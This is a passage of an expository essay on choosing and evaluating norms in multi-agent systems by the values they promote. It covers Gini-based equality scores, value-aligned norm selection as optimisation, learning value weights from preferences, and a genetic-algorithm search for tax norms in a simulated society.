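Gini = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*).

The Gini index is 0 when all agents own the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent among many owns everything. The equality score is 1 − 2 × Gini, so perfect equality scores +1.

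Suppose four agents own 10, 20, 30 and 40. The six pairs differ by 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30, which add up to 100. The Gini formula counts each pair twice, so its numerator is 200. Its denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800. The Gini index is therefore 0.25 and the equality score is 0.5.

Now the host takes 20 per cent of everyone's wealth and shares it out equally. The agents pay 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each gets 5 back. The wealth gap between any two agents shrinks by a fifth, and so does the Gini index. But if the richest agent evades the tax, the others raise only 12, and the evader still collects its share of 3.

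| What happens | Wealth afterwards | Gini index | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Everyone pays | 13, 21, 29, 37 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The richest agent evades | 11, 19, 27, 43 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

If an agent successfully evades the tax, the society ends up slightly less equal than it would with no tax. If the host catches the evader half the time and makes it pay what it owes, the alignment of the tax with equality is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.54. The tax does better than no tax only if the host catches the evader more than one time in six. Alignment therefore depends on how the agents behave and how well the host monitors them, as well as on the text of the norms.

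The alignment score also depends on how long the simulation runs, so two designers who stop at different points will report different alignments for the same tax. If everyone pays, a second round lowers the Gini index to 0.16 and raises the score to 0.68, and after ten rounds the score is about 0.95.

### Counting improvement instead

Sierra and colleagues had earlier defined alignment through preferences between states. A number between −1 and +1 expresses how much an agent prefers one state to another with respect to a value. The alignment of a norm is the average of these numbers over all transitions in the sampled paths, so it measures improvement per step.

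Suppose that an agent's preference is the fall in the Gini index. The 20 per cent tax then scores 0.05 in its first round and 0.04 in its second, an average of 0.045. On Montes and Sierra's definition, the tax scores 0.68 over the same two rounds. The two measures differ most in a society that is already equal. A norm that leaves four agents with 25 each, as they were, scores +1 for the outcome and 0 for improvement. The +1 may overstate the norm's contribution, since the agents might have stayed equal without it. To measure that contribution, a designer has to compare the norm with having no norm.

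Because preferences belong to individual agents, two agents can disagree about whether a norm promotes a value. Sierra and colleagues tested this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. They compared no tax, a progressive tax that took 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a flat tax of one third.

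They then ranked the taxes by four attitudes to equality, using 20,000 simulated games of ten rounds for each comparison:

- **A smaller relative gap between the players is better.** The progressive tax came first whenever one of the players always made the same move. The flat tax tied with no tax, because it reduces both players' gains in proportion.
- **A smaller gap is better, provided that I do not lose by it.** The taxes tied, except that the progressive tax came first when the other player always defected.
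- **More for me is better, provided that equality does not suffer.** The results were the same as for the previous attitude.
- **More for me is better, whatever happens to equality.** Having no tax came first or shared first place every time.

When both players moved at random, they ended up roughly equal, and no tax regime did better than another on any reading. The last attitude is hardly a version of equality, but a reasonable person might hold either of the two in the middle, and would then often see no reason to prefer the progressive tax.

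### A good end by a bad route

If we judge norms only by the final state, we can approve a terrible way of reaching it. Suppose the host of the four-agent society considers two plans, each lasting two months. The first is the 20 per cent tax, levied twice. Under the second, one agent holds everybody's money for the first month, and then the host divides it equally.

| Plan | After month 1 | After month 2 | Final score | Average score, including the start | Lowest score |
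|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax twice | 13, 21, 29, 37 | 15.4, 21.8, 28.2, 34.6 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Pool, then divide | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.50 |

By the final score, pooling the money is clearly better, although three of the four agents could not have paid a bill for a month. Montes and Sierra mention that a designer may instead score every state along the path and take the average or the minimum. Either choice reverses the ranking in this example, but the two can give different results elsewhere, because a long good period can make up for a short disaster in an average, while the minimum depends only on the worst state.

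Adding up the improvement at each step may not solve the problem, because gains and losses can cancel out. Under the second plan, the Gini index rises by 0.5 and then falls by 0.75. The total improvement is 0.25, which is the difference between the first state and the last, so the sum does not reflect the bad month. The same cancellation occurs with the first of the four attitudes in the prisoner's dilemma. A measure has to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, or score the states in between, to account for the bad month.

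Even if every state has a score, the score may not reflect how the money moved. If four agents have 25 each, they may have agreed to share, or one may have robbed another. If the designer wants the score to reflect that difference, the state description has to include a record of thefts.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

Van de Poel distinguished three things people may mean when they say that a technology "has" a value. The intended value is what the designers were trying to achieve. The realised value is what the system brings about when it runs. The embodied value is one that the designers successfully built into the system.

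On his account, a technology embodies a value if it meets two conditions: its designers designed it for that value, and its proper use serves the value because of how they designed it. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly made pacemaker meets the first condition but does not serve the patient's well-being, so it does not embody well-being. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it for killing, so it does not embody killing.

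Van de Poel applied the same test to technical norms. A norm embodies a value if people designed it to serve that value and carrying it out in the system does so. For rules meant for people, he added the condition that everyone concerned follows them. By this standard, the tax on the four agents embodies equality, because the host chose it for that purpose and it narrows the gaps when all four pay. When the richest agent gets away with evading the tax, the result is slightly more inequality.

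Montes and Sierra calculate a norm's alignment with a value from the norm's predicted effects, without considering the designer's intentions. A parking rule that unintentionally spread wealth more evenly would align strongly with equality, though van de Poel would not say that it embodied equality.

The distinction is useful when something goes wrong. If a tax would narrow the gaps but too few agents pay it, the host needs better enforcement. If the gaps would persist even with full compliance, it needs a different tax. Sometimes the designers' aims need to change. For example, van de Poel says that if an AI system unexpectedly discriminates, its designers may have to add fair treatment to the values they design for. He also argues that once a harm occurs systematically, as when a recommender system keeps people in filter bubbles, the designers have an obligation to redesign the system even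 though they never intended the harm.

### Effects and duties

Montes and Sierra take a consequentialist approach, judging norms only by their outcomes. The deontological view holds that some norms matter in themselves, regardless of their outcomes. Montes and Sierra find that view implicit in earlier work that took each norm's support for a value as given.

The tax on the four agents is a good reason to look at a norm's effects. A designer who assumed that the tax supports equality would never learn that one successful evader can reverse the result.

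But judging norms by their outcomes can also lead us to endorse norms that most people would reject. Suppose the host of the second-hand market finds that publicly fining one randomly chosen honest seller a week frightens ten cheats into delivering. If honesty is defined as the share of items delivered, this policy promotes honesty. Many people would object that the host has a duty not to punish the innocent, even if doing so increases deliveries.

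A consequentialist designer can respond by including wrongful fines in the description of the state and scoring any state that contains one at −1. This handles the weekly fine, but it does not make the prohibition a duty. Alignment is an average, so better results the rest of the time can offset a small risk of wrongful fines. Someone who believes in the duty may object to that trade-off. Yet a duty that allowed no risk would rule out all fines, since every realistic monitor sometimes accuses an honest seller. The disagreement is about whether any amount of good can justify a deliberate wrong, which cannot be settled by simulation.

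The two views can be combined. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) treats norms as limits and values as driving forces. An agent first sets aside every action outside the acceptable region and then picks the most valuable of the rest, so no amount of value can justify crossing the limit. In the same paper, agents can also judge the norms by the outcomes they oblige, permit or prohibit, so an agent may obey a norm that it endorses only weakly. A host could choose rules in the same order, first excluding all normative systems that deliberately punish innocent sellers and then looking for the best score among the others.

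### The choice of proxy

The weakest point in the whole construction is the formula that stands in for the value. The Gini index is a respectable measure with a long history, and it still leaves out things that people care about. Each of these three societies has a total wealth of 100 and a Gini index of exactly 0.25:

- The agents own 10, 20, 30 and 40.
- One agent owns nothing, and the others own 33⅓ each.
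- Three agents own 16⅔ each, and the fourth owns 50.

All three get an equality score of 0.5. A norm that moved the society from the first state to the second would count as making no difference, even though it ruined one agent. If the designer cares about equality in order to prevent destitution, the wealth of the poorest agent would be a better proxy.

The index also does not measure how much there is to share. A norm that destroyed almost everything and left each agent with 1 would earn a perfect score, a problem that philosophers call levelling down. This cannot happen in Montes and Sierra's tax society, because the norms return the whole common fund to the agents. A designer who used the same score for a market where fines are not returned to the agents would lose that protection. A proxy can thus be safe with one set of norms and dangerous with another, and an automatic search for high-scoring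 norms is quite likely to find the dangerous ones. Other proxies are more disputable to begin with, such as the tax society's measure of fairness, which is highest when all the evaders are among the poorest.

Agreement about which states are better does not settle the formula either. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example, adapted here to train journeys. An express scores 1 for speed and 0 for cheapness, a slow train scores 0 and 1, and a third train falls in between on both. A traveller likes the express best, then the slow train, then the third. If the third train scores 0.3 for speed and 0.3 for cheapness, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for cheapness reproduce the traveller's order. If it scores 0.3 and 0.7, no weights do, because ranking the express above the slow train requires a larger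 weight for speed, while ranking the slow train above the third requires a larger weight for cheapness. Yet both sets of scores rank the trains in the same order on each value. The exact scores therefore matter as soon as a designer has to trade one value against another.

### Are values the kind of thing one can build in?

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, see a deeper problem than a poor choice of formula. They criticise van de Poel by name and argue that values are not fixed things that anyone can insert into a machine, because people interpret values together and the interpretations change. Respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring a patient's informed consent to experiments. Companies and activists still disagree about what counts as privacy.

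Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker with an online advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The platform auctioned advertising space, and advertisers of consumer goods bid more to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias came from the code together with the advertisers' budgets, the stereotypes behind those budgets, and the meaning that people gave to the result, not from the code alone.

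This objection is stronger against talk of values "in" a program than against Montes and Sierra's model, where alignment depends on what happens in the whole system. The advertising case even supports their focus on outcomes, since nobody could have found the bias by reading the auction's rules, but counting who saw the advertisement revealed it at once. The objection does count against the fixed semantics function. Montes and Sierra let the meaning of a value vary between settings, but within a setting the designer decides it once, and the people affected may later come to see it differently. A host that takes this seriously has to reconsider the formula from time to time, as well as the norms.

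### Learning what people value

Researchers have begun to infer values from people's choices instead of relying on a designer's judgement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. They assumed that saving time, saving money, and comfort were the values behind these choices. Their program learned a score for each value and weights showing how much a traveller cared about each, and it grouped travellers with similar weights.

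With a single set of weights for everyone, the model matched 80.7 per cent of an average traveller's choices. Dividing travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, raised this to 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about money. The groups were consistent with the purposes of the journeys, even though the program had not used that information. Business trips were more than twice as common as average in the group that cared mostly about time, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common as average in the group that cared mostly about money.

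A comparison model that did not use the three values matched 96.4 per cent of the choices. However, its scores agreed with the definitions of the values only about half the time or less, so it could predict people's choices without explaining them in terms of time, money or comfort. A host that must justify its norms publicly may reasonably accept the less accurate model based on the values. Still, the gap in accuracy suggests that a weighted sum of three simple values leaves out a good part of what influenced the travellers' choices.

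The survey is also a weaker answer to Johnson and Verdicchio than it may seem, because the travellers' choices determined the weights but the researchers decided what the values meant. They defined comfort, for example, as more frequent trains and fewer changes. In the 28 per cent of cases where one route had more frequent trains and the other had fewer changes, the program could rate either route as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is why the model with a single set of weights put almost all the weight on comfort.

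A later paper from the same group, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to behaviour that unfolds over many steps. The program first learns what each value means from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, and then infers an agent's weights from what the agent does. The tests used simulated agents, so the researchers knew the right answers. Some agents were firefighters torn between sound professional practice and saving people at all costs, and others were drivers on a map of Shanghai's roads. The learned models' predictions of which of two behaviours an agent would prefer were right more than 99 per cent of the time for the firefighters and at least 95 per cent for the drivers.

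The program inferred the wrong weights for one of the drivers, who gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. It inferred about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights led to almost the same routes as the true ones because roads that save fuel tend to save time as well, so the program could not tell from the driver's behaviour which of the two the driver cared about. This matters to someone who writes norms because a new norm can separate things that used to go together. If a speed limit saved fuel but made trips longer, someone relying on the inferred weights would wrongly conclude that this driver saw some good in it.

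*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two lines of work. Its program learns the shared meaning of the values, the weights of several groups, and a way of acting suited to each group, though so far only in artificial environments. All three methods assume that members of a society agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

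Even with better data, a host would still have to decide whose weights to use. A railway, for example, has one timetable for everyone. If it follows the preferences of the 262 travellers who want comfort, the 38 who want low fares may have to pay for that comfort, even though their incomes are lower on average.

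## Choosing norms from a list by the values they support

Once a host has decided whose ranking of values to follow, it still needs rules that fit the ranking, and it may have far too many to choose from. For example, the French website Parlement et Citoyens, where citizens help to write laws, had collected 1,411 proposed articles in 11 consultations by November 2017 (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018, *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*). Some proposals in such a list will contradict each other, others will overlap, and the budget rarely covers them all.

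Serramia and colleagues treat choosing norms as an optimisation problem. The decision maker supplies a list of candidate norms, states which values each norm supports, and ranks the values. A program then looks for the best set of norms that can be in force together. The method doesn't simulate the agents' behaviour, so the result depends on the decision maker's account of which values each norm supports rather than on measured outcomes.

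### Which norms can stand together

The group's first paper on the problem, by Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, defines three relations between norms:

- **Exclusivity:** the two norms are incompatible, like a permission to cross a border freely and an obligation to register a passport there.
- **Substitutability:** the two norms are interchangeable, like registering a passport and filling in a form with the same details.
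- **Generalisation:** one norm covers everything that another does. "All passengers must fill in the form" generalises "Visitors must fill in the form".

A set of norms is conflict-free if no two exclude each other. It is non-redundant if no two are substitutes and none generalises another. A set that meets both conditions is sound. The program also never selects all the special cases of a general norm together, because a form for locals plus a form for visitors amounts to a form for everyone. A single norm is always sound, so the search can always return at least one norm.

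The border example in the 2017 paper has five candidate norms: free crossing, passport registration, the form for everyone, the form for locals and the form for visitors. If the aim is only to include as many norms as possible, four sets tie for the largest. Each combines either free crossing or passport registration with either the form for locals or the form for visitors.

Two of those winners look wrong, because a rule that lets every passenger cross without doing anything else conflicts with a rule that makes locals fill in a form. The program accepted the pair because its input listed free crossing as incompatible with the rule that makes everyone fill in the form, but not with the narrower versions of that rule. A later version of the example adds the missing exclusions. The program cannot detect a conflict that nobody entered. A reader can spot the gap among five norms, but with a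 thousand there are about half a million pairs to check.

Marc Serramia's doctoral thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021), reduces this risk by deriving the relations between norms from relations between the actions they regulate. For example, two norms are incompatible if one permits or obliges an action that the other prohibits, or if they permit or oblige two actions that nobody can perform together. The decision maker still has to describe the actions correctly, but no longer has to compare every pair of norms by hand.

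### From a ranking to a score

To compare sound sets, the 2018 method first turns the ranking of values into numbers. Each value *v* gets a utility

*u*(*v*) = ε + the sum of the utilities of the values ranked immediately below *v*,

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each value to make ties unlikely. A value therefore always gets a higher utility than the ones below it.

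The decision maker also gives each norm a support rate for each value, from −1 (the norm totally demotes the value) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (it totally promotes the value). The score *U* of a norm is the sum of its support rates, each multiplied by the utility of the value concerned, and the score of a set is the sum of its norms' scores. If *x*ᵢ is 1 when the set includes norm *i* and 0 when it does not, the problem is to

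maximise Σ *x*ᵢ*U*ᵢ, subject to *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of norms that cannot stand together.

Off-the-shelf optimisation software can solve problems of this form.

Suppose the host of the second-hand market ranks honesty above privacy and is considering four rules. If we set every ε to 1 for simplicity, privacy has a utility of 1 and honesty a utility of 2.

| Candidate rule | Support for honesty | Support for privacy | Score |
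|---|---|---|---|
| Traders may use a pseudonym | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Traders must show their real names | 0.8 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Sellers must list known defects | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Buyers must delete the seller's address after delivery | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first two rules cannot be adopted together. Four rules make 16 possible sets, including the empty one, and 12 remain after removing the four that contain both. The best of these combines the rules on real names, defects and address deletion, with a score of 3.2. Replacing real names with pseudonyms gives 3.0. A host that ranked privacy first would instead prefer pseudonyms, which would then score 1.4, compared with −1.2 for real names.

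A margin of 0.2 is small when the numbers are guesses. If the host decides that pseudonyms don't harm honesty, the −0.2 becomes 0, the pseudonym rule scores 0.8, and the option with pseudonyms comes out ahead, 3.4 to 3.2.

The utilities are equally hard to justify. The ranking places honesty above privacy but doesn't show by how much, and in this example real names win only if honesty has more than 1.8 times the utility of privacy. Under the 2018 formula, the random numbers determine that ratio. If the program draws them uniformly, real names win about 60 per cent of the time and pseudonyms win the rest, even though the ranking and support rates stay the same. The thesis removes the randomness by giving the lowest-ranked value a relevance of 1 and each higher value one more than the sum of all those below it (1, 2, 4, 8). This makes the result repeatable, but there is still no particular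 reason for honesty to count exactly twice as much as privacy.

### Too many rules

Adding up scores may favour over-regulation. If every support rate is zero or positive, adding another compatible norm can never lower the total, so the program will keep adding norms as long as they are compatible.

Negative support rates provide some protection, but only if somebody enters them and the program uses them. In the 2018 version of the border example, free crossing totally promotes free movement and totally demotes safety, each of the other norms does the reverse, and society ranks free movement first. The paper's solution is free crossing plus one of the narrower forms. But under the paper's formula, adding a narrower form reduces free movement more than it increases safety, so the best set is free crossing alone, and the published solution is correct only if one ignores demotion.

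Serramia and colleagues answer the worry about over-regulation by counting costs. Their full objective adds three terms, with weights that sum to 1:

- how many of the proposed norms the chosen set represents, where a general norm can also stand for the norms it covers;
- how much of the budget the set leaves unspent;
- how much of the total available value score the set achieves.

The set also may not cost more than the budget. Costs can include non-monetary ones, such as social effects, if the decision maker can quantify them.

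Suppose the market's host gives equal weight to values and costs and none to representation. Three of the four rules cost nothing to run, but checking that buyers have deleted addresses would take 2 units out of a budget of 10. The address-deletion rule scores 0.6 out of the four rules' total of 3.6, so it adds about 0.17 on the value side. It subtracts 2/10, or 0.20, on the cost side, so the program drops it.

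This answer works only in part, because the first term of the objective rewards the program for including as many proposals as it can. Serramia and colleagues defend that term by arguing that every candidate on the list is already acceptable. The thesis adds a constraint that excludes any norm whose value score is zero or negative, which keeps out useless and harmful norms but still allows many that are only slightly useful. A host that worries about the burden on traders could add autonomy to its list of values and give every obligation a negative rate for it.

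### Lists of thousands of norms

Checking 12 sets by hand is easy, but the number of possible sets doubles with each new candidate norm. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, even without values, by showing that it includes a well-known hard problem about networks. If each norm is a dot and a line joins any two norms that exclude each other, the largest conflict-free set is the largest group of dots with no lines between them. No known method finds that group quickly in every case.

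Serramia and colleagues ran 27,000 tests on artificial lists of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 norms to see whether the problem, though hard, is manageable in practice. They varied how many norms generalised others and how many excluded each other, and set the budget at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a reference cost. The tests gave equal weight to representation and cost, and left values out. In the hardest cases, an ordinary desktop computer needed on average 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000.

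The ratio of generalisations to exclusions had the largest effect on solving time. When the ratio was high, the solver finished almost at once, because choosing a general norm eliminates every norm beneath it. Solving times rose steeply as the ratio approached zero, and lists with no generalisations were the hardest to solve. The effects of generalisations and exclusions are difficult to separate, because lists with fewer generalisations also had more exclusions by design. A larger budget slowed the solver only slightly.

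The second round of tests added values to the hardest kind of list, with every support rate set to 1. These are some of the median times in seconds:

| Candidate norms | No values | Random links between norms and values | 80% of norms support the least preferred values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 6.28 | 6.82 | 6.37 |
| 5,000 | 199.39 | 227.27 | 190.91 |

Values made little difference to the solving time for small lists. For the largest lists, linking norms to values at random added about 14 per cent. When most norms on these lists supported unimportant values, solving took slightly less time than it did without values, because the solver could discard those norms early. A case is hard when many norms have similar scores. The thesis uses a somewhat different formulation and reports faster times, with a medium-difficulty case of 5,000 norms taking about 50 seconds.

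The method could therefore easily handle a list as long as the French one. But these experiments measured only speed. They used artificial norms and either uniform or random support rates, so they provide no evidence that the selected sets would benefit a real society.

### Ranking without numbers

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, part of the same group, abandoned the support rates in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). They argue that decision makers find such numbers hard to provide and that turning qualitative judgements into numbers is prone to errors and bias. They also found that the 2018 utility can favour a less important value simply because more norms support it.

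A longer version of the border example shows this. One norm lets everyone cross freely. The other six, which include a passport check, a security check and a customs form, all promote safety and exclude free crossing. Society ranks free movement above safety, so the old formula gives free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. Free crossing scores 2, but the passport check, the security check and the customs form together score 3, so the program picks those three even though they promote the lower-ranked value.

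In the new method, the decision maker says only whether a norm promotes a value or not. The program then works in three steps:

1. It ranks the norms. It compares any two by how many top-ranked values each promotes, and looks at the next rank of values only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.
2. It ranks sets of norms in the same way. The set with more norms from the best class wins, and lower classes matter only in a tie.
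3. It converts this order into whole-number weights for the solver. Each norm in the lowest class weighs 1, and a norm in any higher class weighs one more than all the norms below it put together.

At the border, the six safety norms weigh 1 each and free crossing weighs 7, so free crossing outweighs all six combined. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved that the sound set with the greatest weight always ranks first among sound sets, so the program doesn't have to rank every possible set.

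In the second-hand market, the real-name and defect rules promote honesty and weigh 3 each, while the pseudonym and address rules promote privacy and weigh 1 each. The set with real names, defects and address deletion totals 7, and the same set with pseudonyms in place of real names totals 5, so the first is chosen. The host no longer has to decide whether pseudonyms harm honesty by 0.2 or not at all, and the method uses no random numbers.

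The method also ignores how badly the real-name rule damages privacy, because the 2020 version considers only the values that a norm promotes and leaves demotion to future work. Because a higher-ranked value always takes precedence, a rule that helps honesty slightly is chosen over any number of rules that protect privacy a great deal. Few people rank their values that strictly. A host that would give up a little honesty for a lot of privacy needs a method that accounts for how strongly each norm supports a value. As a compromise, the thesis proposes that the decision maker label the degrees of promotion and demotion instead of giving them numbers.

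The new method does not prevent over-regulation either. One of its axioms is that adding a norm never makes a set worse, which Serramia and colleagues justify by assuming that every candidate is beneficial. The number of norms supporting each value also still decides the outcome when values rank equally. If society values free movement and safety equally, each of the seven border norms weighs 1, and three compatible safety norms beat free crossing. Free movement loses because the list has only one norm for it, so anyone who can add proposals to the list has some power over the result.

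### Where the support rates come from

The early papers take the support rates as inputs. The thesis gives them a mathematical basis, starting from actions. Following earlier work in ethics, it treats a value as a standard for judging both what people do and what they fail to do. For example, walking past an accident without helping the injured goes against solidarity.

Each value therefore comes with two judgements of an action, both between −1 and +1. One, written α⁺, is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the other, α⁻, is how praiseworthy it is to skip it. A negative number means blame. The two may not both be positive or both negative, since it would make no sense to praise someone for helping and also for not helping. The basic formula for how far an obligation promotes the value is

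(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2.

A prohibition of the same action gets this number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of it, which the decision maker chooses.

Serramia Amoros applies this to the agent that finds garbage blocking its way to work, the situation the reinforcement-learning researchers also used. Taking the garbage to the bin scores 1 for civility, and leaving it scores 0 because the garbage is not the agent's own. The trip to the bin scores −0.5 for timeliness, and skipping it scores 0.5. An obligation to use the bin promotes civility by 0.5 and demotes timeliness by 0.5. If civility ranks first and counts double, the obligation's total is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A permission has half the strength and scores 0.25, so the obligation looks better.

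Yet most people would say that cleaning up a stranger's garbage is good but not required. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. To reflect this, a second formula multiplies the promotion from obliging a praiseworthy act by the blame for skipping it. Nobody is to blame for leaving the garbage, so the obligation no longer scores anything for civility and its total falls to −0.5, while the permission's total stays at 0.25. The best set now permits agents to use the bin and prohibits them from throwing garbage aside. This partly addresses over-regulation, because it stops the program from making every good deed compulsory.

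The same example shows how much the method depends on a careful list of candidates. If timeliness ranks first, the method selects a norm that obliges agents to throw the garbage aside whenever it blocks them, even when it may hit somebody. Two milder candidates, one permitting and the other obliging agents to throw it aside only when nobody is near, scored lower. The scoring doesn't set a limit on harm, so the decision maker has to remove unacceptable norms before the program starts.

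### Support that nobody has checked

Montes and Sierra object that the function linking norms to values enters the calculation "without further justification", which is a strong objection. They also class the method as deontological. That label fits only partly, because the method adds up scores and trades one value against another, which a system of duties would hardly do.

The thesis addresses part of this. Anyone can now trace a support rate back to a judgement of an action and dispute that judgement. A host can also ask people whether it is wrong to hide a defect, which is easier to answer than how far a disclosure rule would promote honesty on a scale from −1 to +1.

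The answer does not address what happens once the norm is in force. The thesis requires that a norm's promotion of a value depend only on how people judge the action and on whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits it, so whether anyone will obey the norm cannot affect its score. A ban on hiding defects gets the same score whether every seller ignores it or every seller respects it. The score would also fail to account for the evader in the society of four agents.

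Adding up scores causes a similar problem when norms depend on each other. A fine for late delivery and a rule that makes buyers report late parcels each achieve little without the other. The method gives each norm a fixed score regardless of which other norms are chosen, so it may select only one of the two.

### When declared support is the better choice

Outcomes are a better basis for choosing norms when someone can measure or predict them well. But a simulation needs a model of how the agents behave, which the host of a new open market may not have. If the designer invents that behaviour, the simulation will produce precise figures that only reflect the designer's assumptions. It is then more honest to state a judgement openly, and people can challenge that judgement without understanding code.

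Some sets of proposals are also too varied to simulate. A city with two thousand ideas about parks, parking and pensions has no single model in which to test them, but a panel of residents could say in a few weeks which values each idea supports. Some values also do not show up in the state of a system. If people object to a rule because it humiliates those who must follow it, they are objecting to what the rule demands, which cannot be assessed by measuring wealth afterwards.

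The host can also use declared support to cut a long list down to, say, ten rules, then check these by simulating those it can model and trying out the others for a month. If real names reduce fraud no more than pseudonyms did, the real-name rule's declared support of 0.8 for honesty was wrong, and the host can correct it and select again.

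## Searching for the best norms by simulation: a society that pays taxes

Selecting norms from a list works when each norm is either in force or not. But many norms contain numbers, such as a tax rate, which can take any value from 0 to 100 per cent. A panel of residents could say that taxing the rich supports equality, but could hardly say whether a rate of 27 per cent supports it better than 35. Montes and Sierra use a program to choose the numbers. It simulates a society under each candidate set of norms, scores the society's final state, and searches for the set with the highest score.

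### Two hundred agents and a common fund

The society has 200 agents, 10 of which are evaders. Each agent starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. The model ranks the agents by wealth, divides them into five groups of 40, and updates the groups as wealth changes. Every round has four steps:

1. Law-abiding agents pay tax into a common fund, at the rate for their group.
2. Evaders pay nothing unless the authority catches them, in which case they pay the tax plus a fine.
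3. The fund grows by 5 per cent, as if someone had invested it.
4. The authority pays the whole fund back to the agents, evaders included.

Four norms govern these steps:

| Norm | What the designer sets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | A rate for each of the five groups | 0 to 100% |
| Redistribution | The share of the fund that goes to each group, whose members split it equally | The five shares add up to 100% |
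| Detection | The chance of catching an evader in a given round | 0 to 50% |
| Fine | The extra payment from a caught evader | 0 to 100% |

A normative system in this society is therefore a list of twelve numbers. The 50 per cent limit on detection reflects the difficulty real tax authorities have in finding evaders. Agents cannot go into debt, so an agent that owes more than it has hands over everything. Montes and Sierra present the model as a toy example to illustrate their method and warn against treating it as a reliable picture of tax policy.

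### Scores for equality, fairness and both

The equality score is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, measured after ten rounds. The starting society scores 0.34.

Fairness, in this model, means that evaders suffer for evading. Its score is

fairness = 2 × (share of the evaders who are in the poorest group) − 1.

The score is +1 if all ten evaders are in the poorest group and −1 if none are. At the start, about a fifth of them are there by chance, which gives a score of −0.59.

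The combined score is the product of the equality and fairness scores, with a minus sign if both are negative. A state with 0.8 on each gets 0.64, while a state with 1 on equality and 0.1 on fairness gets only 0.1. Montes and Sierra call this a demanding choice, because a high score requires both values at once. They do not mention an odd consequence, which is that when fairness is negative and equality is positive, more equality lowers the combined score. With fairness at −0.5, for example, raising equality from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the combined score from −0.1 to −0.4. This does not happen when both scores are positive, as they are under the winning norms, but a designer who copied the formula for a harder case could end up with a search that avoids equality.

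### How the search works

The program uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. Here each candidate is a complete list of twelve numbers, and the search goes as follows:

1. The program creates 100 candidates with random numbers inside the limits.
2. It tests each candidate by simulating 500 societies for ten rounds and averaging the scores of their final states. That average is the candidate's alignment with the value.
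3. It draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one as a parent. It finds a second parent in the same way.
4. It mixes the parents' numbers to produce new candidates. A child's number can lie anywhere between those of its parents, or up to a quarter of the distance beyond either. Parents with detection rates of 20 and 40 per cent can have a child with any rate from 15 to 45. A further adjustment keeps the redistribution shares at 100 per cent.
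5. Once there are enough children, they replace the old population, except that the five best old candidates take the places of the five worst new ones. The best score found so far can therefore never get lost.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until a candidate scores above 0.9, or the best candidate has not changed for 50 generations, or 500 generations have passed.

Testing one generation takes 50,000 simulated societies, so a search that ran to the limit would need 25 million.

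Many faster methods calculate how the score changes when a number changes slightly, then adjust the number in the direction that raises the score. They need a formula for that rate of change, and nobody has one here because the score is an average over random simulations. A genetic algorithm needs only the scores. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, an earlier version of the work, recommend it for that reason but allow any method that suits the problem. They also concede that even a fairly small number of norms can produce a search space too large to explore.

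### The winning norms

The program ran one search for each score and found these norms. The rates and shares run from the poorest group to the richest.

| | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Redistribution shares (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
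| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

It is hard to see from these numbers what the norms do to anyone. A rough calculation helps. At the start, the five groups own 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on average. If everybody pays, one round changes those averages as follows:

| Group | Start | Equality norms | Fairness norms | Norms for both |
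|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 23 | 13 | 13 |
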